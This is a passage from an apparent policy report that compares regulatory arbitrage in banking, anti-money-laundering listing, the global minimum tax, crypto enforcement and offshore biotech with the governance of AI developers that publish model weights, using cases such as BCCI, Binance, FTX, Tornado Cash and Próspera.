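The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran it from London for most of its life, and it had offices in about 70 countries.

No supervisor was responsible for the whole BCCI group. Luxembourg was formally the home state, but nearly all of the business was elsewhere. The Bank of England could inspect the British branches but regarded Luxembourg as the main supervisor. Until 1987 one accounting firm audited the Luxembourg bank and another audited the Cayman one. Several supervisors began meeting in 1988 to share information, but each still had authority over only its own part of the group. In June 1991 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse reported massive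 fraud to the Bank of England, and on 5 July authorities in several countries shut BCCI down.

Split supervision helps a dishonest bank because the same capital can be counted twice. For example, a parent bank in one country has €100 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and puts €60 million of it into a subsidiary bank in another country. One supervisor sees a bank with €100 million of capital and the other sees a bank with €60 million. Together the banks seem to have €160 million, but the group has only €100 million.

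Then the subsidiary makes a €50 million loan that the borrower will never repay. It sells the loan to its parent at full price just before its annual accounts are due and buys it back before the parent's accounts are due, so the loan appears in neither set of accounts. Consolidated accounts treat the two banks as one on a single date and cancel their holdings in each other, which leaves €100 million of capital and a €50 million loan. They don't show that the loan is bad, so a supervisor also has to inspect the bank.

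The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from leading economies, had published principles for dividing up this work in 1975 and revised them in 1983, but they were only recommended guidelines. In July 1992 the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned some of them into standards that members expected each other to meet:

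1. One capable home supervisor watches the whole group. It receives consolidated information on the group's worldwide business and checks it, by inspection or other means. It can forbid company structures that obstruct supervision and stop the group from opening in particular countries.
2. A bank needs consent from both its home and host supervisors before it opens abroad. The host considers the application only after the home supervisor has agreed.
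3. The two supervisors agree that each may collect information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory.
4. If the host finds that a bank's home supervision falls short, and the home authority is not working to improve it, the host should keep the bank out. Its only other option is to admit the bank and take over full supervision of the local business itself.

The last standard gives the others their force. Luxembourg belonged to the committee, so the other members expected it to meet the standards. The standards could also put pressure on non-members like the Cayman Islands without their agreement, because London or New York could refuse to let a bank from a poorly supervised country open there. *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations* (Zagaris, 1992) predicted that the real pressure would fall on small jurisdictions. The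 United States had already passed a law in December 1991 requiring foreign banks to show that they had consolidated supervision at home. In 1995 the EU went further and required a bank's head office to be in the same member state as its registered office, so a bank could no longer register in Luxembourg and run itself from London.

A law review article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the new standards were not a significant improvement because they were hard to implement and left gaps that banks could use. *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), which the Basel Committee wrote with supervisors from offshore centres, addressed some of these problems with 29 recommendations for overcoming obstacles to the 1992 standards. One obstacle was bank secrecy law, which could prevent a home supervisor from seeing the records of a bank's foreign branch.

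### Whether ordinary banks respond to lighter rules

BCCI was a fraud, so its case is weak evidence of how honest banks behave. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, used data on loans and other assets that banks from 26 countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared the yearly growth of these holdings with survey measures of how strictly each country regulated its banks, controlling for differences in wealth, population, distance, language and legal institutions.

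They found that money tended to flow from strictly regulated countries to more lightly regulated ones. Foreign banks' holdings grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most, a considerable difference given that average growth was only 2.9% a year. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the strictness of capital rules in a bank's home country raised the growth of lending abroad by about one percentage point. The same increase in the receiving country reduced growth by about 0.8 points. Data on 301 large banks showed a similar pattern in where they opened branches and subsidiaries.

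Light rules alone did not attract much money. In a separate test, a comparable improvement in creditors' legal rights was associated with inflow growth about six percentage points higher, several times the effect of any single banking rule. Differences in regulation also mattered much more when the receiving country was rich and had strong property rights. Houston and colleagues conclude that this eases, but doesn't remove, the fear of a race to the bottom.

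Governments may also change their rules in response to money flows, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by using factors such as a country's latitude, which may have shaped its institutions but should not directly affect bank lending. The results held up, although whether latitude affects lending only through regulation is debatable. The data also end before the worst of the financial crisis, after which many countries tightened their rules.

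A later study supports a less worrying interpretation. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 cross-border bank takeovers announced between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the countries of the banks they bought. But share prices rose more around the announcement when the buyer came from a stricter country, which suggests that investors expected better-run banks rather than more reckless ones. However, share prices measure gains to shareholders and would not show a risk that fell on taxpayers.

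The banking evidence partly supports Nussbaum, since firms do respond to differences in rules. It also fits the pattern among AI start-ups, which go where they can find investors and customers. A bank needs reliable courts to recover its loans, and a start-up that sells subscriptions needs them too. A group that gives its model away needs them much less, so a poorly governed haven might suit it better than it would suit a bank.

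### Lists of risky countries

Money laundering is harder to control than bank lending because the people who move the money want to hide it. Criminals can pass money through a country that doesn't check who owns companies or bank accounts, and it then reaches other countries looking like ordinary business income. The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set common standards against this.

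FATF cannot fine a country or a bank. It works through reviews and public lists:

- Experts from other countries visit and judge whether a country's laws meet the standards and whether they work in practice.
- A country with serious weaknesses usually gets a period to correct them. If it does not correct enough, it agrees to an action plan and goes on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.
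- FATF checks progress up to three times a year. When a country has largely finished its plan, experts visit again before FATF removes it.
- Countries that do not cooperate can go on the "black list", and FATF asks other governments to take measures against the most serious cases.

Monaco made its commitment in June 2024. According to FATF (2026), it had substantially completed its plan by June 2026, after reforms such as stronger penalties for hiding a company's owners. FATF removed it from the grey list in October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The black list still contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (Newsroom America, 2026). FATF also lists wealthier countries and countries with a financial industry. In early 2021 the grey list included Panama and the Cayman Islands.

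The grey list affects a country mainly through foreign banks. A bank in a listed country usually needs an account at a larger bank, often in New York, to clear its dollar payments. The larger bank may earn little from the account and can face heavy penalties if criminals use it, so closing it can be cheaper than checking every payment. FATF says it does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries and does not want banks to cut off whole classes of customers. But the US Treasury tells American banks to consider FATF's lists when they review their procedures, and many banks are cautious.

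Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They found that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and other flows each fell by about 3% of GDP or more. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect.

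Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimate the fall at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Part of the gap arises because they tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, and banks often start withdrawing while a country is still under review. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that only 40% to 70% of the effect reversed after a country left the list, probably because closing a banking relationship is easier than rebuilding one.

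Lagarda and Verastegui note that the fall in capital inflows they found shows that countries have a reason to cooperate, but not that criminals launder less money. Some of the money may have moved to informal channels, since Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unexplained items in listed countries' international accounts. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite critics who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which governments pass the laws reviewers want but lack the staff to apply them.

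Poor countries have also carried much of the burden. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. The least developed countries now enter the process only if FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they can get two years to improve first. FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. The change followed complaints that FATF was too lenient on powerful members, according to IFC Review, a trade publication on offshore finance. One of FATF's own reports had named the United States, Australia and Switzerland for failing to regulate professions such as lawyers and estate agents properly, but none was on the grey list.

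### Account data and the minimum tax

Tax evasion depended on a similar gap. A French resident could put undeclared money in a Swiss account, and the French tax office could learn about the account only if it already knew to ask about that person. In 2010 the United States passed FATCA, a law that requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. A bank that refuses loses 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a similar standard under which tax authorities send each other account data every year without being asked. More than 100 jurisdictions have joined.

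Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in 2020 that the OECD standard had reduced the deposits foreigners held in offshore centres by 11.5%. They also found signs that some money had moved to the United States, which has not joined the standard. The United States receives data on Americans' foreign accounts but sends less in return. The standard was meant to close small havens, but it made the United States more attractive to people who wanted to hide money.

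A company can reduce its tax by booking profits in a subsidiary in a low-tax country, without involving a bank. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, the group owes about €10 million more, ignoring an allowance for staff and buildings. Three rules decide which country may collect the extra tax.

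| Order | Rule | Who collects the missing tax | Covers US-parented groups since January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Domestic top-up tax | The country where the subsidiary booked the profit | Yes, where that country has such a tax |
| Second | Income inclusion rule | The parent company's home country, or sometimes that of a company between the two | No |
| Third | Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group operates | No |

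The order removes much of a haven's reason to keep its taxes low. If the haven doesn't collect the €10 million, another country can, so the company saves nothing and the haven loses revenue. Ireland expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Speck asks whether countries will now compete through new incentives instead, such as returning some of the money as subsidies.

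The United States then won an exemption. In June 2025 the G7 agreed not to apply the second and third rules to US-parented groups, and Congress then dropped an extra tax it had been considering on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the official reason for the exemption was that American law already taxes these groups' profits adequately. But the American tax on foreign profits is looser in one respect, because it lets a group average high taxes in one country against low taxes in another, while the international minimum applies country by country.

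On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted the arrangement, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026). American groups still owe any domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). The exemption is open in principle to other countries with suitable tax systems, but Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported that only the United States had qualified when the agreement took effect. The deal preserved the minimum tax, and a business group that advises the OECD said it had averted possible retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD's Business Group Says* (2026). But the exemption covers the home country of many of the largest groups the tax was meant to reach. The United States is also home to many leading AI developers, so it could probably secure a similar exemption from an international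 safety rule.

### Why published weights are harder to control than money

Governments made progress in finance without first persuading every haven to cooperate, because money is useful only if other people accept it. A bank in the Cayman Islands usually depends on other banks to pay out its dollar deposits, and its customers want to buy houses in London and shares in New York. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for ABLV, a Latvian bank it accused of money laundering. Depositors withdrew their money, and the European Central Bank declared the bank failing within two weeks.

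A person who has downloaded Quillback's model could keep running it on a private machine without anyone's cooperation, even if Quillback went bankrupt and every bank closed its accounts. Money moved offshore leaves its original location, and each transfer usually creates a record at two banks, whereas copying a model leaves the first owner's file in place and nobody needs to record the new copy.

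Quillback's paid service is closer to banking, because it depends on card companies and other firms with offices in large markets. Training is somewhat similar, because it depends on a few chip suppliers. The American chip rule of November 2026 resembles consolidated supervision, because it treats a local subsidiary according to its headquarters and ultimate parent. But bank supervision covers small banks too, while a small AI developer can stay below the chip rule's threshold.

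The global minimum tax can leave out companies with less than €750 million in revenue and still reach most multinational profits, because large groups earn most of them. AI safety laws with revenue thresholds similarly assume that companies with high revenue create most of the danger. That assumption is less secure, because a small group can give away a capable model while earning almost nothing.

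Anti-money-laundering law takes the opposite approach and makes banks check even their smallest customers. A three-person company has to prove who owns it before it can open an account. To the extent this works, it is because nearly every business needs a bank. Publishers of model weights depend less on hosting sites, because users can pass files directly to each other.

Financial supervisors could also learn from failures. The Basel principles of 1975 followed the 1974 collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, and the 1983 revision came after Italy's Banco Ambrosiano failed through a Luxembourg subsidiary. The collapse of another bank, BCCI, then led to the 1992 standards. The losses were large but mostly financial, and BCCI's liquidators eventually recovered most of what its creditors were owed. A regulator who finds a dangerous ability in an AI model a year after its release can tighten the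 rules for the next developer but cannot recover the copies already made.

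## What crypto shows about companies without a home and code without an owner

BCCI needed branches, vaults and thousands of staff. A crypto business can be a few programmers with a website, registered almost anywhere and open to customers everywhere, which makes it a closer precedent for a company like Quillback. Governments have reached several of the best-known crypto businesses, but usually years late and after people had lost money. They had the most success with companies large enough to want bank accounts, licences and respectable investors.

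### Mining after the Chinese ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. Whoever guesses right adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and a country's share of the world total shows how much mining happens there. Miners need little besides machines and electricity, so they can move to wherever power is cheap.

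In May 2021 China had about 44% of the world's Bitcoin hashrate. The government then cracked down on mining, citing financial risk and energy use, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share at zero by July. The American share had doubled to about 35% by August, and the Centre's ranking for that month, quoted in Alper's *China’s Global Bitcoin Hashrate Share Leaps up from Zero to Over 21%*, placed Kazakhstan and Russia next.

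The centre's next figures showed a sudden rise in covert mining in China. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported that China had 21% of the hashrate by January 2022, second to the United States with 38%. Most of the rise came in one month. Forkast reports that Chinese mining went from nothing in August 2021 to 30.47 exahashes a second in September (an exahash is a billion billion guesses).

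The zero was probably never accurate, since miners are unlikely to have reinstalled so many machines in a month. Cambridge estimates location from internet addresses, and miners seem to have hidden behind overseas proxies until they thought it safe to stop hiding, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Still, a great deal of mining did stop. The hashrate of the whole network, which anyone can estimate from the ledger without knowing where the machines are, fell by about half between May and early July 2021 and recovered by around the end of the year.

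Miners who moved to Kazakhstan strained its electricity grid, and the government cut off their power in January 2022. Others kept mining secretly in China. Bitcoin News cites an estimate by the mining company Luxor that, four years after the ban, China had 14% of the world's hashrate, third behind the United States and Russia. Luxor's figure of 145 exahashes a second is nearly five times what Forkast gave for September 2021, though Luxor's method differs from Cambridge's.

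China's strict government, which controls the country's electricity grid, drove out perhaps half of the crypto mining industry in two months, and the miners who left rebuilt their operations abroad within half a year. Large AI training runs would be harder to hide than mining, because a mining machine can work alone in a shed with a slow internet connection and a training chip normally cannot. Retraining a downloaded model is closer to mining, because it needs only a few machines. Miners could also ship their equipment out of China freely, while American licensing rules still apply to advanced AI chips abroad.

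### Exchanges and the customers who gave them away

A crypto exchange holds customers' money and coins and matches buyers with sellers. Binance, the largest, opened in China in 2017 and left within months, when the government closed exchanges there. It went to Japan, where the regulator warned it in 2018, and then announced a move to Malta. In 2020 Malta's regulator said it had never licensed the company. That year Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, defended its lack of a headquarters by pointing out that Bitcoin had no office either.

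US law requires a business that transmits money to register if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States, wherever it is located, so American prosecutors did not have to work out where Binance was. They alleged that Binance had operated without registering since August 2017, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange's AML-Related Violations*.

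The sanctions charge depended on American customers too. Binance's software automatically matched them with customers in Iran, in at least 1.1 million transactions worth more than $898 million (InvestmentNews' *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty*). Binance had announced in 2019 that it would block Americans, but prosecutors said it kept its most valuable American customers by helping them conceal where they were.

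Binance and Zhao pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion, including a $1.8 billion criminal fine and $2.5 billion in forfeited gains. The pleas came six years after the alleged offence began. The Justice Department had been investigating since 2020, and Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, as The Peak's *C ya, CZ* notes.

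Zhao flew to Seattle to plead guilty anyway. He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Banks and payment companies avoid an exchange under indictment, and the settlement let Binance keep trading under an outside monitor. Clearview AI had no such incentive to settle with European regulators, and a group that gives its model away would have none either.

FTX did have a headquarters, which it moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, after the islands passed a law designed to attract crypto companies. The local regulator registered FTX but did not discover that it was lending customers' deposits to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

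Most of the victims lived far from the Bahamas. The bankruptcy plan, which a US court approved in October 2024, promised most customers about 118% of what they were owed, valued in dollars at November 2022 prices. A customer with one bitcoin on the exchange would therefore get roughly $20,000, although a bitcoin was worth more than $60,000 when the court approved the plan.

Customers in Japan did much better. Japanese law made FTX's local subsidiary keep their assets separate from its own, so they could withdraw their money from February 2023, two years before the main plan began to pay. Japan could protect its residents despite weak supervision in FTX's home state because FTX had agreed to set up a licensed Japanese company, and because the people at risk were FTX's customers. But people harmed by a misused AI model may never have dealt with its developer.

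The United States moved quickly once FTX had collapsed. Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried at the US government's request on 12 December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy. He was an American who had raised money from American investors, and he was living in a country that had an extradition treaty with the United States. In March 2024, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### One licence for thirty countries

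The EU tried to avoid repeating this by licensing crypto companies in advance. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to them since 30 December 2024. A licence from one national regulator is valid in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area, according to CryptoSlate's *European watchdog warns of ‘inadequate’ Malta crypto licensing for MiCA regulations*. Because the rules are the same in every country, companies can shop only for the regulator who applies them.

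Malta granted licences quickly. It had run a similar national scheme since 2018, and its regulator, the MFSA, presented this as experience. But CoinGeek describes a Reuters report in which a senior regulatory official doubted that such a small country could approve so many companies so fast with proper checks.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed the MFSA's handling of one company and published its findings on 10 July 2025. It judged that the MFSA fully met expectations on staff and resources and largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on authorisation, because several "material issues" were still unresolved when it granted the licence (BusinessNow.mt). The reviewers could not see why the MFSA had not used the application to make the company fix its main deficiencies first, according to Agence Europe's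 *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation allowing cryptocurrency firms*. The MFSA had the most power over the company at that stage. MFSA (2025) welcomed the review as confirmation that it was largely meeting expectations overall. One company's file is weak evidence about a country's licensing, but it shows how a single hasty approval can give a company access to 30 markets.

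In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly. Their statement, AMF's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European* (2025), calls direct supervision the only way to prevent companies from choosing between countries opportunistically. The three regulators also warned that they might have to use MiCA's emergency powers against companies licensed by another member state. They wanted to stop licensed brokers from passing European customers' orders to platforms outside the EU that do not follow equivalent rules.

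The European Commission went further in December 2025 and proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto companies (Arendt's *Market Integration Package*). At a meeting on 5 May 2026, however, a broad majority of finance ministers wanted ESMA to take on only significant companies, according to the Council of the EU. Draft reports in the European Parliament also softened the transfer. PwC Legal notes that the Czech and Italian lower houses objected to the wider package because they thought member states should keep these powers, although Italy's market regulator had been one of the three asking for central supervision. The Council's presidency set a deadline of October 2026 for governments to agree a position, after which they will negotiate with the Parliament. On that timetable, national regulators will keep supervising crypto companies into 2027 at least, and they will probably supervise the small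 ones permanently.

The AI Act does not have this weakness for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone supervises them. Quillback would answer to the same AI Office whether it appointed its representative in Malta or in Paris. The rules for high-risk systems are closer to MiCA, because national authorities enforce them. Some of these systems need a certificate from an approved testing body, and the company can choose a body in any member state.

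### Code that nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A small group of developers put it on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019, and it held no licence that a regulator could revoke. Judge Don Willett explains how it works in the appeals court's opinion, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool and receives a kind of password. Anyone with the password can withdraw the same amount to a different address. If only one person uses the pool, an observer can easily match the withdrawal to the deposit, but with thousands of users this becomes very difficult.

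The pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter, remove or control them.

The US Treasury put the crypto mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which barred Americans from using it. The Treasury alleged that the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued. One of them had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and Willett accepted that such tools have lawful uses. He also cited figures that tied nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 to money laundering.

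On 26 November 2024 the court ruled for the users. The sanctions law lets the president block foreign "property", and the court held that the pools were not property because nobody could own them or exclude anyone from them. It also noted that the sanctions did not stop the hackers from withdrawing their money. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, point out that the court did not decide whether the Treasury can sanction smart contracts that somebody can still change, or whether Tornado Cash counts as an organisation that the Treasury can list.

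The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025) quotes the Treasury secretary as still "deeply concerned" about North Korean hacking. According to Paul Hastings, the government argued that the delisting ended the case, and the users objected that it was trying to escape a judgment. In April the trial court sided with the users and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions.

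### How far published weights resemble the pools

Like the makers of the pools, a developer cannot control a model once people have downloaded it. Sanctions against the developer would not stop anyone from running a copy, and the people most likely to obey the sanctions would be those who meant no harm.

The ruling may not carry over to models, because developers usually publish weights under a licence, which implies that they own something. But the same sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a developer could argue that weights on a public website qualify. Neither point is settled.

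In practice weights are mostly harder to control than the pools:

- Ethereum's ledger is public, so an exchange can see that coins came out of a Tornado Cash pool and refuse them. Someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no public record.
- A mixer needs a crowd. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency and helped the government build its criminal case, reported that deposits fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions. Each honest user who left made the mixer worse for criminals. A downloaded model works just as well if nobody else has it.
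- Nobody can change the pools, but anyone can retrain a model, which may make it more dangerous than the version its developer released.

Hardware is an exception to the parallel between crypto and AI, at least for the largest models. Users pay a small fee to run Tornado Cash on other people's computers, while most people who use the largest models still depend on a cloud provider.

### Prosecuting the programmers

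Governments that could not switch off the code prosecuted the people who wrote it. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024)). He has been out of detention since early 2025 while he prepares his appeal. The appeal had no hearing date by mid-2026, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone who cannot change a program should be held responsible indefinitely for how others use it.

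In the United States, a jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, in August 2025 on one count related to transmitting money without a licence. It could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that his retrial on those two charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison, will begin on 26 April 2027. The judge had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal when she set the date.

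Neither case is a close model for prosecuting an AI developer. Both rest on laws made to stop people moving criminal money, and no comparable offence covers publishing a model that a stranger misuses. The developers had also kept working on the parts they could still change around the pools, such as a register of middlemen who paid users' transaction fees for a charge, so a developer who uploads a model and does nothing more would have a stronger defence.

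The programmers were a small team, but that did not protect them once billions of dollars had passed through their software. No government acted until three years after the launch, which is a short time by crypto's standards.

| Business | Started | First major action against it or its founder | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | 2017 | Lawsuit by the US derivatives regulator, March 2023 | At least 1.1 million transactions between American and Iranian customers |
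| FTX | 2019 | Founder's arrest, December 2022 | About $8 billion of customers' money missing |
| Tornado Cash | 2019 | US sanctions, August 2022 | $7 billion laundered, by the Treasury's allegation |

These cases probably make the authorities look more effective than they are, because the cases are famous partly for having ended in enforcement. Nobody has a good count of the small exchanges and mixers that no government pursued. A three-year delay would also be worse in AI, because developers could publish many generations of models before a regulator dealt with the first.

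Where the Tornado Cash developers lived determined which of them faced trial. Pertsev was in the Netherlands and Storm in the United States. American prosecutors charged a third developer, the Russian Roman Semenov, alongside Storm but have not been able to arrest him. Quillback's founders divide their time between San Francisco and Singapore, so an American prosecutor could reach them easily. A European prosecutor would have to request their extradition or wait for them to travel to Europe.

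## What biotech shows about risky research that moves abroad

The FTX bankruptcy could repay most customers because they had lost only money. Medical research is a closer comparison to AI, because its safety rules exist to stop the work itself from injuring people, and a court often cannot undo the injury. Some biotech companies run experiments abroad because it is cheaper or faster, and still intend to sell the product at home. Others go abroad to do something their home country forbids.

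### Trials that move for money

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can halt the trial. Many American start-ups run their first human trials in Australia instead. There, an ethics committee reviews the trial, and the company then notifies the national medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which doesn't evaluate any trial data at that stage. Some riskier treatments must go through a slower process in which the TGA reviews the data before the trial starts. The TGA can also inspect trial sites and demand information once a trial is under way, according to the law firm Mallesons' guide *Navigating Australia's clinical trial landscape*.

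Australia also gives cash refunds of up to 43.5% of eligible research spending to companies with a turnover below A$20 million, so a trial that costs A$2 million could bring a refund of A$870,000.

An overseas company cannot sponsor an Australian trial, according to the TGA's *Clinical trial notification (CTN) form* (2024). An American start-up therefore opens a subsidiary there or hires a local firm to act as sponsor, so the regulator has someone in Australia who is responsible for the trial. The EU's authorised representative for foreign AI providers is a weaker version of this because the Commission cannot fine the representative.

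These companies avoid an American filing, but they still have to meet American safety standards because they need the FDA's approval to sell the drug in the United States. A trial abroad does not need the FDA's permission, but if a company wants to rely on the results, the trial must have followed good clinical practice and the FDA must be able to check the data by visiting the site. Under a rule in force since October 2008, good clinical practice includes approval by an independent ethics committee and the informed consent of participants. A company that skipped these steps in Melbourne to save a few weeks might have to repeat the trial.

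Good clinical practice is also an international standard. Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a common version in 1996, and Australia and many other countries use it too. A company can submit a single well-run trial to several regulators, which gives it a reason to follow the standard even where local inspectors seldom visit. This resembles the Brussels effect, except that the FDA doesn't need to pursue companies abroad, because they need its approval to sell their drugs in the United States.

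A large market can raise standards elsewhere only to the level of its own. Before 2008 the FDA judged foreign trials by the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles from the World Medical Association. *Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2008) replaced the declaration with good clinical practice. Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports that health advocates objected that the change weakened ethical protections. The FDA may also never see the trials that went worst, because a company that gives up on a drug after an early foreign trial has no reason to submit the results.

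### A birth arranged across a border

Some women carry harmful mutations in the DNA of their mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. In mitochondrial replacement, a doctor moves the chromosomes from the woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children. Since December 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from accepting applications for trials involving embryos with deliberate heritable changes, so nobody can lawfully run such a trial in the United States.

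John Zhang, the head of a fertility clinic in New York, split the procedure for a "three-parent baby" between two countries. The clinic made the embryo in New York, froze it and sent it to Zhang's clinic in Mexico, which transferred it to the mother. She gave birth in April 2016, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA tells NYC fertility physician to stop marketing 3-parent babies*. New Scientist quoted Zhang as saying that in Mexico "there are no rules". César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano examined Mexican law in 2017 and concluded that the team had broken federal regulations on fertility research, which suggests that weak enforcement can make a country seem to have no rules.

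The FDA (2017) wrote to Zhang 16 months after the birth. It classed the embryo as a drug and a biological product, and found that exporting it met none of the exemptions for unapproved products. Zhang had promised in April 2016 not to use the technique in the United States for foreign procedures until the FDA authorised a trial, but the businesses went on advertising it as a cure for mitochondrial disease and a solution to age-related infertility. The agency asked Zhang to explain in writing how he would prevent a recurrence, and named no penalty. Zhang still owned the New York clinic in June 2022, when the agency sent it a further warning letter (*Zhang Medical P.C. dba New Hope Fertility Center*, 2022).

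The FDA could claim jurisdiction because the clinic made the embryo in New York. If the whole procedure had taken place in Mexico, the FDA would have had no export to object to. Zhang also had a business and patients in Manhattan, so the FDA could reach him much more easily than European regulators could reach Clearview AI. Even so, the agency acted only after the birth and used one of its mildest tools.

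### Próspera's customers

Próspera, a special zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, openly advertises its light regulation. A medical company there can adopt the rules of one of several dozen countries or propose its own, as long as it carries liability insurance. Two companies working on gene therapies against ageing have used the zone, according to *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (Fattorini, 2025). Minicircle, headquartered in Texas, set up a clinical site there in 2021. Unlimited Bio incorporated there in 2024, and its chief executive has said the lax rules help the company pursue its goals.

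Minicircle has charged about $25,000 for an injection meant to build muscle. At that price, 100 customers a year would bring in $2.5 million, enough to support a small company, though a successful drug can earn hundreds of times as much in the United States. The customers fly to Roatán for the injection, so American regulators have no import to stop. A company that sells its treatment only abroad never has to show the FDA its data, unlike one that runs a trial in Australia and then seeks to sell in the United States.

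The zone's legal status is uncertain. The Honduran Supreme Court struck down the first version of the zones law. The second version survived in 2013 only after a constitutional amendment and the arrival of four new justices, according to The Intercept (2024). Honduras repealed the law in 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the framework had been unconstitutional from the start (Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*). The zone's backers called the court "stacked" in their *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025).

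The ruling barred new zones but left the fate of existing ones unclear (Stabroek News, 2024, *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional*). In 2026 the zones were still legally void (Cruz, 2026, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*). Yet in June Próspera was consolidating its hold on its part of Roatán, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). On its website, Próspera warns residents and businesses of risks that include violence and expropriation. In September it asked the government for talks after the state attorney's office filed a complaint against two people linked to it (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*).

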